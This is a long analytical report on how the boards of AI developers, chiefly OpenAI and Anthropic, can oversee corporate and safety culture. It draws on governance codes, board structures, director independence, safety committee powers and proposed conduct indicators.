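Principle B needs some adjustment for a developer with a fixed mission. An ordinary board whose strategy conflicts with its purpose can rewrite the purpose, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors don't have that freedom because the mission is in the founding documents. If a strategy of rapid releases has led staff to treat safety tests as a formality, the directors must consider whether the strategy has to change, as well as how to talk to staff about testing.

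Provision 2 also has a weakness that matters more at an AI developer than at an ordinary manufacturer. The board seeks assurance from management that management has corrected the problem. If the problem is that executives override safety staff, the board should not accept those executives' word that it has been fixed.

The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) partly fixes this. It is optional and consists mostly of prompts for directors. The FRC lists 13 signs of a possible culture problem, including a dominant chief executive, pressure to meet targets, high staff turnover, lack of access to information, tolerance of rule-breaking and fear of speaking up. The list is too sensitive to use as a checklist, since almost any fast-growing company would show several of the signs. It also includes sub-cultures, although Schein expected different occupations to develop their own cultures.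 The FRC recommends establishing a benchmark first, so that directors can tell what has changed.

The FRC suggests that boards use many kinds of evidence, including exit interviews, promotion decisions, the use of non-disclosure agreements, near misses, and how people treat internal auditors. Near misses are especially relevant to AI developers. OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server a week before the Hugging Face attack, and a board that routinely received reports of near misses could have asked why staff planned to resume the tests.

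Many of the FRC's suggested questions might make a chief executive uncomfortable. Directors might ask how the company decides on key promotions, what happens to top performers who ignore its values, and what evidence there is that the chief executive takes criticism. At an AI laboratory, a director could check whether any of the last five people promoted to head a research team had a record of disregarding safety staff. This would take an afternoon and probably tell her more than a presentation on values.

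But the FRC also expects the chief executive to lead the work of embedding culture and to keep the board informed of progress. This is sensible because part-time directors can't do that work themselves, but it means the board gets most of its information from the person it is assessing. The FRC therefore suggests periodic assurance from inside or outside the company, and asks whether internal audit has enough independence and a clear mandate to review culture.

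Much of this thinking goes back to the FRC's *Corporate Culture and the Role of Boards*, a 2016 report on how boards and executives could steer corporate behaviour. The FRC wanted boards to pay continuous attention to culture instead of waiting for a crisis. Deloitte's *FRC reinforces the importance of corporate culture*, a briefing on the regulator's work, suggests that companies monitor breaches of their code of conduct, and the reasons for them, to see how far the culture that leaders want has spread. An AI developer could do the same each time a team skips a step in its safety framework. If the team found the step unworkable, the framework needs fixing, but if they assumed nobody would mind, the problem may lie in the culture.

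### What other codes add

Most national codes contain something on culture or ethics, but some have practical devices that the British one lacks or leaves vague.

Under the fourth edition of the Australian code (2019), a listed company should have a code of conduct and a whistleblower policy. It should also ensure that the board or a board committee is told of any material breach of the code of conduct and any material incident that staff report under the policy. This is less ambitious than asking a board to assess culture, but easier to check. If OpenAI had applied such a rule to its safety framework, someone would have had to decide whether the suspicious activity of June 2026 was material, and would have been responsible for any decision not to tell the SSC.

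Under the Dutch code, when a company has separate management and supervisory boards, the management board creates the culture and the supervisory board oversees how it does so. If the company has a works council or similar body of employee representatives, both boards should discuss conduct and culture with it. This lets supervisors talk regularly with representatives whom management didn't choose. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to have a works council in the United States, but either could ask staff to elect a small panel to meet directors.

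South Africa's King V, which the country's Institute of Directors published in October 2025, treats an ethical culture as one of the results that good governance should produce. It is intended for every kind of organisation, including nonprofits. It takes an "apply and explain" approach throughout, so an organisation has to explain how it puts each principle into practice, even if it follows them all. British companies already have to explain how they apply the Principles in the UK Code, but not the Provisions.

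The UK's Charity Governance Code is the closest fit for the OpenAI Foundation. The code is voluntary, and its 2020 edition asked trustees to create a supportive culture that helps achieve the charity's purposes. Trustees can therefore judge a culture by what it does for the people the charity exists to help. For the Foundation's directors, that means asking whether habits inside OpenAI Group make artificial general intelligence more or less likely to benefit humanity, which high staff satisfaction would not show.

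### The EU's measure on risk culture

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale harms that such models could cause. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice to help them comply. Under Measure 8.3 of its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, so that people responsible for these risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, contains seven examples of indicators:

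- Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks have enough independence to do it without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.
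- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it easy to find.
- The company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have good reason to believe.

Some of these indicators are far easier to satisfy than others. A company can tell workers about the whistleblower policy with one email a year. It is harder for management to produce a good result in an anonymous survey, at least if staff believe that it is anonymous. The indicator on reporting channels is useful because it would identify the hypothetical laboratory where anyone may stop a launch but nobody does. The indicator on retaliation covers only information for public authorities, so it doesn't clearly protect researchers who write to their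 own board, as the three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed did.

The seven indicators are only examples, and the code sets no minimum number. It is firmer about structure. Under Measure 8.1, the Commission will presume that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it meets certain conditions. A board committee or other independent body must oversee systemic risk, and the executive who monitors it must not also run research or product development. OpenAI's SSC looks like the kind of body the drafters had in mind. Measure 8.2 requires the board to oversee whether the people responsible get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code has no similar presumption for culture, so a signatory cannot tell from the text whether it has done enough.

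OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the promise of a healthy risk culture. It had given up its status as a benefit corporation little more than a year earlier. Meta refused to sign.

Signing is optional, and a provider can show in other ways that it complies with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is convenient because it lets companies rely on the chapter to meet their duties on systemic risk, as the European Commission (2025) confirms. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

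These powers enforce the Act, whose duties on systemic risk don't mention culture, so a company is unlikely to be fined just because its staff are afraid to speak. Culture is more likely to come up after an incident, when officials want to know why no one acted on warnings and whether the company kept the promises it relied on to show compliance. Enforcement also requires staff, and when the chapter came out, the experts who had led its drafting said the Commission needed many more skilled people and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100.

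The public will see little of this, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. They must also keep records of their processes and key decisions and show them to the Commission's AI Office on request. Investors in a British company can at least read its account of its own culture. The European code lets the regulator ask for much better evidence, but outsiders have to trust the regulator to do so.

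### What companies report in practice

Britain has the longest record of how companies respond to culture provisions, because the FRC and several accounting firms regularly review annual reports. Compliance appears high. In 2025 Grant Thornton examined the reports of 216 of Britain's 350 largest listed companies and found higher compliance on purpose and culture than in any other area. About 96% clearly stated a purpose and 91% a set of values.

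The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) is less positive about the same year. Most of the 100 companies it covered mentioned embedding culture, but many did so in generic terms, and the majority did not say what their directors were doing to promote it. Several companies repeated the Code's instruction to align culture with purpose as evidence that they had done so.

Contact with staff followed the same pattern. Seventy-five companies reported that directors had met employees face to face, but only 25 described what they discussed or heard. Sixty had named a director to listen to the workforce, and 16 of those did not mention whether that director had spoken to any employees during the year.

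Principle P of the UK Code calls for executive pay that fits the company's purpose and values, as the FRC's *Corporate Culture* notes. But Grant Thornton's *Governance is growing but is it growing in the right places* found that only 13% of companies used culture as a measure in annual bonuses, and 6% in long-term incentive plans.

Some companies do better, and the FRC reproduced two of their disclosures as useful examples. Haleon, a consumer health company, told investors that its board had reviewed culture under five headings, including people and reward, and had drawn up a plan with milestones for checking progress. Smith+Nephew, which makes medical devices, reported five listening sessions with directors and an analysis of 4,346 survey comments. However, it listed only favourable outcomes, such as 92% employee engagement and a workplace award. The sessions and comments presumably raised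 some complaints, and the disclosure would have been more convincing if it had described how the board dealt with one.

The revised Code has not yet changed company reporting much. Under its new Principle C, companies should report on board decisions and their outcomes. In the first review under the new edition, the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) found that companies too often described their boards' discussions and decisions but not the effects. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the review, reports that companies tended to describe initiatives on particular attributes of their culture rather than how they embedded and monitored the culture as a whole.

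Thirty-nine of the 100 companies in that review departed from at least one Provision, up from 25 the year before. The most common departures were on the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and the annual review of the board's performance. An outsider can easily check each of these, such as whether a chair has served more than nine years, whereas almost any board can say that it monitors culture.

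The FRC has been making this complaint since at least January 2020, when it called for more attention to culture (Hinks, 2020, *FRC governance report calls for 'greater focus' on culture and strategy*). Its 2023 review found many examples of generic language, according to The Accountant's *Strides made in corporate governance reporting but more work needed*. In 2024 more than 20 companies disclosed clear culture metrics and targets, but KPMG noted in its summary of that year's review that reporting had become broader but not deeper. Deloitte's *Corporate reporting insights 2026* still found repeated Code wording, though some boards showed how they checked whether the desired culture had taken hold.

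All of this evidence is about companies' reporting. The quality of an annual report depends partly on who drafts it, so it may not reflect how conscientious the board is. The reviews therefore cannot show whether companies that follow the codes behave better.

### Do codes only produce standard phrases?

A sceptic could reasonably conclude from these reviews that culture provisions mostly lead companies to produce statements with little substance. Boards have an incentive to write them, because admitting that staff are afraid to speak up would alarm investors and might help someone suing the company, while repeating a sentence from the Code carries no such risk. "Comply or explain" strengthens this incentive, because a company has to justify a departure in detail but can claim compliance in a line.

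The FRC expects Principle C's focus on outcomes to improve reporting. A decade of similar findings is a reason to doubt this, though companies have reported under Principle C for only one year and the FRC may be right. South Africa's "apply and explain" approach is also unlikely to solve the problem, since British companies already have to explain how they apply Principle B, and some only restate it.

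A better reply is that the paragraph in the annual report is the least important result of a culture provision. A board that puts the FRC's questions to its chief executive and checks the answers with more junior staff will learn something even if its public account is dull. OpenAI and Anthropic have an advantage because no national code binds them, so they can do this work without making a public statement and write frankly about what they find.

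But a board that reports to nobody can easily let the exercise lapse in a busy year. The directors could give their findings in confidence to people who have power over the company but own no shares in it. For Anthropic, those would be the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and for OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### Tasks on which the codes agree

The codes differ in force and in detail, but they broadly agree that a board should:

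1. Spell out the conduct that the company's purpose and values require, clearly enough for staff to recognise a breach.
2. Behave that way itself, including when a director or the chief executive hears bad news.
3. Check regularly how people behave, using several sources and not only management's account.
4. Make sure that serious breaches and concerns reach the directors, and that nobody suffers for raising them.
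5. Check that pay, promotion and discipline favour the conduct the company says it wants.
6. Obtain evidence that management has corrected what was wrong, and record what changed.

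## Decide who sits on the board and what powers it holds

Directors can do these things only if they are willing to displease management and have the power to act on what they find. Both depend on choices that founders and their lawyers tend to make early and rarely revisit, such as who appoints the directors, what else those directors own, and whether the safety committee has staff.

### Who appoints the directors

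Shareholders of an ordinary listed company elect its directors, but usually from a list the existing board has drawn up. A chief executive with influence over the list can fill the board with friends within a few years. A mission-bound developer can guard against this by letting people who own no shares in it choose the directors, but someone must also choose those people.

The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's directors through its Class N shares. Under its memorandum with the California Attorney General, only the Foundation can appoint them, but its power to remove them is not exclusive, so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors. Those shareholders would gain little by doing so, because the Foundation would choose the replacements.

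The Class N shares also carry vetoes. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to rewrite its mission or its governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or (with some exceptions) create other shares that carry a vote on directors. These vetoes protect the Foundation's control, but none covers budgets, senior appointments or bonus plans, which affect daily conduct far more. If the Foundation dislikes how the Group handles those, its main remedy is to change the Group's directors.

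The Foundation's board alone decides whether to give up the Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission or a material cut in the shares' rights. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would probably have to go to court to stop it.

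Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Like OpenAI's Foundation directors, the trustees choose their own successors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" and doubt that they reliably serve either investors or the mission.

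The Trust acts through Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. This stock earns no money and carries no vote on most other matters. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out. If they lost confidence in him, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them.

The Trust's majority depends on the board's nominating committee, which must consent to the seventh director. Nasdaq usually expects independent directors to control nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust, which was meant to make the board more independent, has so much power over it. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

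### How Anthropic's Trust could end

A large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and approve of it, because trustees who know that stockholders can dismiss them are less likely to act recklessly. An older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details and not showing that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

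Both wrote before Anthropic filed its prospectus, which changed who can override the Trust. If the founders' majority of the general vote also applies to this decision, outside investors cannot abolish the Trust without them. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could overrule the Trust with the help of employees, who have their own Class E shares with votes on limited matters.

This protects the Trust from impatient outside investors. It is less reassuring when the problem is culture, because the people who could abolish the Trust are the ones it would be criticising. If the trustees concluded that nobody at Anthropic dared to contradict a founder, they would have to consider that the founders might ask the staff to help remove them. The staff might refuse if most of them agreed with the trustees, but they also own shares and could lose a lot of money in a public fight.

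Under the prospectus, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, KSL reports. Many American companies have abandoned staggered terms because they make directors slower to respond to shareholders. The arrangement would slow a hostile buyer, but it would also slow shareholders who had a good reason to replace directors who had ignored a problem.

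### How many directors serve only the mission

OpenAI's restructuring agreements required a second director, besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI instead added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. It appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board alone on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. In November the *OpenAI Report Card* counted two such directors out of 11 and suggested that the uproar over the Hugging Face attack explains the timing of Christiano's appointment.

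The campaigners nevertheless accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. The appointment clearly meets Delaware's version, under which at least two Foundation directors must stay off the Group's board. The California Attorney General's memorandum is less clear, because it refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. OpenAI also wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. On a strict reading, one of the existing directors should have left the Group's board. OpenAI instead added a newcomer to the Foundation's board, so nine directors remained on both boards.

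A majority on the Foundation's 11-member board is six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need at least four colleagues who also sit on the Group's board to replace a Group director or do anything else that requires a full vote. Those colleagues may have approved the decision that the Foundation is reviewing. In October 2025, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. The outlet offered no evidence for this, but the structure does little to prevent such deference.

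OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). OpenAI wants to avoid fragmented governance, which is a reasonable argument for some overlap between the boards, since a Foundation board that knew nothing about the business would be easy to mislead. But four or five shared directors could keep the Foundation informed about as well as nine.

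Christiano brings experience the board lacked. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

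A director who has written this in public will find it hard to approve a weak safety case. The OpenAI Foundation said in its announcement that governance is stronger with people who are prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. But Christiano, like his colleagues, is part-time, and he remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI, so the government loses some of the expertise that the SSC gains.

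### What counts as independence

The memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The Group's board decides whether a director meets the second condition, so the directors largely assess one another.

OpenAI's account of its board, which predates the 2026 appointments, describes every Foundation director except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain (2026) agrees that OpenAI complies under a narrow definition of independence, because Altman is the only director who is also a manager. But the coalition found that before Christiano joined, six of the ten directors, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The *OpenAI Report Card* goes further and alleges a pattern of self-dealing, based partly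 on documents that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

| Person | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive and director | About $1.7 billion of Helion, a fusion power company; shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker; more than $2 billion in total across about nine companies | OpenAI discussed buying power from Helion and signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras |
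| Adam D'Angelo, director | Shares in Cerebras; chief executive of Quora | Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a large customer |
| Bret Taylor, chair | Chief executive of Sierra, which makes customer service chatbots | Sierra builds on OpenAI's models and is an official partner |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi, director | Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | The firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
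| David Vélez and Robin Vince, directors | Chief executives of Nubank and BNY | Both banks are customers |

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also owned Cerebras shares. OpenAI signed the Cerebras contract about two months after the restructuring, soon after making promises about its conflict of interest policies. A U.S. House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

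OpenAI's main answer is that the board judges its own members' independence, as the restructuring agreements allow, and that it has policies for conflicts. OpenAI has not published the details of those policies, but an earlier deal suggests how they can work. When OpenAI signed a content agreement with Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. This standard remedy works well enough for a single contract if the approving directors have no stake of their own.

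Recusal works less well when a director's interest is in OpenAI's general growth. A director who owns shares in a chip supplier gains when OpenAI trains larger models and loses when it slows down for safety. But nobody would ask him to sit out a vote on pausing a training run, because the vote isn't explicitly about chips. A delayed model is unlikely to sway Vince much, however, because BNY is a large bank that would only get a new tool a few months late. The critics' count of six includes both kinds of tie, so it is a poor measure of how biased the board is.

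Outside interests don't determine how a director will behave. D'Angelo was already running Quora in November 2023 when he voted with the majority to dismiss Altman. But staff also draw conclusions from their leaders' outside interests. An engineer who has to declare a small holding in a supplier may take the rule less seriously if she reads that the chief executive has $2 billion in companies that do business with her employer.

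A board could deal with much of this by publishing which directors it considers independent and why, as Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to do. It could also ask each director to estimate how much they would lose if the company halved its spending on computing power for a year, and keep anyone whose estimate is large off the committee that can order a pause.

### Which committee owns safety

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024, with Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman as members (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman, the chief executive, helped write them. That September, the board made Kolter chair, removed Altman, and kept D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Christiano became a member two years later.

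The restructuring left the SSC with the Foundation and the models with OpenAI Group, a separate company over which the SSC has no automatic authority. The California Attorney General's memorandum therefore requires a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The SSC can also require precautions short of halting a release.

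The Foundation's full board could still narrow the SSC's powers. Nine of the 11 people who would vote on such a change also sit on the Group's board. The memorandum requires advance notice to the attorney general of any material change to the SSC's authority, but not his consent. That notice is probably the SSC's best protection, because it prevents the board from making the change secretly.

As chair of the SSC, Kolter may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, but he has no vote. Attending is valuable because he can hear how directors talk about safety when the official subject is revenue or pay. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on AI safety and security. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the Group's board. Observers see what the directors see, so if management leaves something out of the board papers,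 Kolter and Christiano will miss it too.

Much of the assessment happens inside the company before a case reaches the SSC. Under OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines which threats to consider, whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards are sufficient. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group, hears its advice and decides whether to release a model, and the board can reverse that decision. Not For Private Gain notes that the newer Frontier Governance Framework does not give the group these responsibilities.

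The advisory group therefore has considerable influence but little formal power. If the group concludes that a model falls just below a threshold, the SSC can still demand more precautions, but the SSC would need a reason to doubt its main technical source. Group members who depend on executives for their appointment may also hesitate to give advice that executives won't like. The SSC could reduce this risk by approving appointments to the group and meeting its members without executives present before major releases.

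KSL reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Drug companies must collect and report side effects under strict rules, so Narasimhan should know what a working system for reporting bad news looks like. But the committee has only two members, which leaves little spare capacity if one is busy with a crisis elsewhere.

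### Who owns culture?

OpenAI could easily end up with no committee responsible for culture as a whole. The SSC oversees safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and releasing models, which covers much but not all conduct. The memorandum also requires OpenAI Group to have committees for audit and risk, for compensation, and for nominations and governance. One committee might therefore hear that staff skip safety checks while another approves the bonuses that encourage them to, without either seeing the connection. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation in September 2026 that the Group's three committees exist, or of who sits on them.

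The simplest solution is to make one committee responsible for culture and write down what information it receives from the others. At OpenAI this should probably be the SSC, because its chair has the right to attend the other committees' meetings. It would need to see bonus criteria, promotion decisions and complaints as well as model evaluations. The compensation committee would still make the final decision on pay, but the SSC could give it a written opinion before it votes.

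One argument against this is that a committee already struggling to review models could lose sight of its main job if it also had to deal with harassment claims and office politics. It could limit itself to conduct that affects safety, such as how teams respond to failed tests and what happens to people who ask for delays, and leave the rest to the audit committee.

### Does the SSC have its own staff?

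The coalition's most practical complaint about the SSC is its apparent lack of staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support oversight of OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. By September, it still had no chief executive of its own. The coalition concludes that OpenAI may be breaking its promise to give the nonprofit the people and resources it needs.

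OpenAI has not answered the charge directly. Taylor came closest at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, when a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that it was a grantmaking organisation and that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety". The coalition thinks his answer ignores the Foundation's duty to oversee the Group. But the question was about research, so his answer does not prove that the SSC lacks support.

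For most technical questions, the SSC can rely on the company's safety researchers. It can ask them for whatever it wants, they know the company's systems far better than any separate staff would, and a few analysts at the Foundation would end up relying on them anyway. The arrangement is much harder to defend for questions of culture, because those researchers report to the executives whose conduct the SSC needs to assess, and few of them will volunteer to a director that their own vice-president discourages bad news.

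Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide the Foundation with the staff and services it reasonably needs, including employees and access to research, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC's members can therefore get help without the Group's permission if their fellow Foundation directors support them, and those directors are responsible if the committee still has no staff.

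Employees borrowed from the Group would still have careers there to think about, so the Foundation should hire at least a few people itself. A sensible minimum might be two engineers who can read evaluation records, an investigator who can interview staff, and a lawyer who works for nobody else at OpenAI. Even if the four cost $10 million a year in total, that would be about 0.005% of the Foundation's stake, which is worth close to $200 billion.

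### How a concern would travel

Suppose an engineer who tests models notices that her colleagues have started recording monitoring checks that fail shortly before a launch as "not applicable" and moving on. Nobody ordered this, and each case has some excuse, but the team has done it 40 times in six months. She mentions it to her manager.

At either company, the concern could end with the manager, who has a launch in two weeks, knows that the earlier models caused no trouble, and promises to tidy up the records afterwards. He does not believe he has hidden anything, and no director will ever know the conversation took place.

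If he does pass the concern on at OpenAI, it might reach the Safety Advisory Group. That group assesses whether a particular model is safe enough, so nobody may think to put a habit spread over several launches on its agenda. An executive could reasonably say that the team has fixed the records for the current model and that the SSC need not hear about the rest. The SSC would then receive results that showed no problem. OpenAI Group's directors would have the same results, so Kolter could attend every meeting of their board without learning of the problem.

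The SSC would have considerable power if it did find out. It could refuse to approve the next release until someone outside the team had repeated the checks, and it could not lawfully take the lost revenue into account. If its other members are the same as in 2024, Kolter and Christiano would need only one more vote. But if the investigation showed that the team skipped checks because its bonuses depended on launch dates, management could argue that bonuses are a commercial matter outside the SSC's approval right. The committee would then have to persuade the Group's board or find six votes on the Foundation's board, mostly from people who also sit on the Group's board.

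At Anthropic, an executive would have to bring the concern to Narasimhan and Liddell or to the whole board. Suppose those two directors wanted an outside investigation and the founders thought it would distract the company. The three directors the Trust elects outright might vote for it, and the three the other shareholders elect might vote against. Directors don't have to vote with the people who elected them, but if they did, the seventh director would decide. She could not have joined the board without the consent of a nominating committee that includes Anthropic's president.

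Before the trustees could respond to a defeat, they would have to learn of the dispute, most likely from one of the directors who had lost the vote. They could then replace directors they had elected, although new ones would take months to learn the company. They could not order the investigation themselves or stop the launch in the meantime.

OpenAI's structure is therefore stronger once a safety problem reaches the SSC, which can stop a release without winning a vote on the Group's board. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake to bias them, but they can act only by changing who sits on the board. Neither arrangement helps much with the manager who plans to correct the records later. A committee with even one analyst could find those 40 entries in an afternoon by searching the test records for "not applicable".

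## Measure whether conduct matches the mission

An analyst could find those 40 entries in an afternoon only if somebody had told her to search for "not applicable". A board has to decide what the behaviour its mission requires would look like before it can learn whether people behave that way. It then needs evidence from sources besides the managers responsible.

### Stated values are a poor guide

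Most large companies publish a list of values, but research provides little evidence that companies with a good list behave better than those without one.

For *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) read the websites of S&P 500 companies. Of these, 85% had a section on culture, about 80% advertised innovation and 70% advertised integrity. Advertised values had no detectable relationship with profitability, market value relative to assets, or the frequency of class action lawsuits. The one exception was that companies that advertised integrity had higher customer satisfaction. In an earlier draft, Guiso and colleagues reported that advertised values were also unrelated to the values that employees, and even managers, shared.

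The economists then examined employees' views, using surveys that the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers, had conducted at 679 companies between 2007 and 2011. The institute invited a random sample of at least 400 people at each company, and about 60% replied. Two of the survey's 58 statements concerned integrity: "Management's actions match its words" and "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices". Companies whose staff agreed more strongly tended to have higher market values. When agreement with the first statement was one standard deviation higher, market value relative to assets was on average 0.19 standard deviations higher, or 0.47 with a different control. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) reached the same conclusion in the version published in the Journal of Financial Economics, that the values employees perceive appear to be relevant, unlike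 those a company proclaims.

This is a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to keep their promises. The companies had also applied for a place on a list of best employers, so they were not typical. For a mission-bound board, a bigger limitation is that the study measured success mostly in money. Staff might consider their managers honest at a company that openly puts speed first.

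In a much larger test, MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* compared the official values of more than 500 organisations with over 1.2 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers. It gave values from shorter lists more weight, so innovation counted for 25% at a company with four values and about 5% at one with 19. It then ranked companies within each industry by how much they emphasised a value and by how favourably reviewers wrote about it. The two rankings were uncorrelated, and for four of the nine values, including collaboration and diversity, the relationship was slightly negative. Reviewers are not a random sample of staff, which could hide a weak relationship but probably not a strong one. Boeing, whose directors faced the oversight claim over the 737 MAX, listed integrity, quality and safety among its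 values.

Most executives seem to think their company's culture falls short. For *Corporate Culture: Evidence from the Field* (2017), Graham, Harvey and colleagues surveyed chief executives and finance chiefs at 1,348 North American firms and interviewed 18 people in depth. Only 16% of respondents said their culture was exactly where it should be, although 52% said it tracked their stated values very closely. At least 36% therefore thought their company lived up to its values but its culture still wasn't exactly where it should be. In the 2022 version of the study, 84% believed their company needed to improve its culture.

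Their explanation depends on a distinction between values and norms. Integrity is a value, while a willingness to report unethical conduct is a norm, or what people do from day to day. The survey suggested that norms mattered at least as much as values for business results. This finding rests largely on executives' opinions of their own companies, but it does give boards a reason to look at norms as well as values.

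### From a mission sentence to an indicator

Because it may take decades to judge whether artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", OpenAI's directors can instead ask at quarterly meetings what staff would be doing that quarter if they took the mission seriously.

The word "all" in OpenAI's mission includes people who will never pay the company anything. If staff take it seriously, they should fix a dangerous fault that affects those people about as fast as one that affects large customers. Engineering logs would show whether they do. A suitable indicator is the median number of days between the first report of a serious safety fault and its repair, measured separately for English and for languages with few paying users. Internal audit should collect it, because the product team would be assessing its own work. The board might ask to be told whenever the median for those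 languages is more than twice the median for English.

Suppose the figures are nine days for English and 41 for Bengali. The team may have nobody who reads Bengali, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone at the company disregards Bengali speakers. But the directors can now ask management about this specific gap, and learn from whether the company hires the people it needs.

The same steps work for other parts of the mission. A technology that benefits humanity must at least not do it serious harm, so staff have to test for harm, act on what they find and report it to people who can stop a launch. The levels in this table are invented, and a board would adjust them after collecting a year of data.

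| Behaviour | Indicator | Who collects it | The board hears if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff fix faults regardless of who pays | Median days to repair a serious fault, by language | Internal audit | One group waits more than twice as long as another |
| Teams complete safety tests before launch | Testing days used against days planned; checks marked "not applicable" | An analyst who works for the safety committee | A team uses less than 90% of the planned time, or skips a required check |
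| People ask for delays when they have doubts | Requests, outcomes, and the requester's pay and role a year later | The same analyst | Management overrules a request, or a whole year passes without one |
| Managers resolve what staff raise | Days each concern stays open; share that staff reopen | Internal audit | A serious concern stays open for 30 days |
| Staff feel able to object | Anonymous survey | An outside survey firm | More than 5% of respondents are afraid, or fewer than 70% of staff reply |

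Each indicator should look different at a company that ignores its mission than at one that follows it. The share of staff who have completed ethics training is a poor indicator because a careless company can reach 100% as easily as a careful one. The number of requests for delay is useful, but only if the board also learns what happened to those requests. A year without any is ambiguous, so the table lists it as a reason to look further.

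The board should set these levels before it sees any results. Otherwise management will decide case by case what is serious enough to report, usually while it is busy with other problems. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, executives told an official inquiry that the "waterline" for reporting operational and compliance problems to them was too high. These executives ran the bank and still heard about problems too late, so part-time directors can expect to hear even later.

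People adapt to whatever a board counts. If directors track the number of days spent on testing, a team can book 20 days and test properly on only 12. The board can reduce this by pairing each number with a small random check of the underlying work, and by changing some of the indicators every year or two. Changing indicators makes results harder to compare over time, but it is probably worth it.

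### What surveys miss

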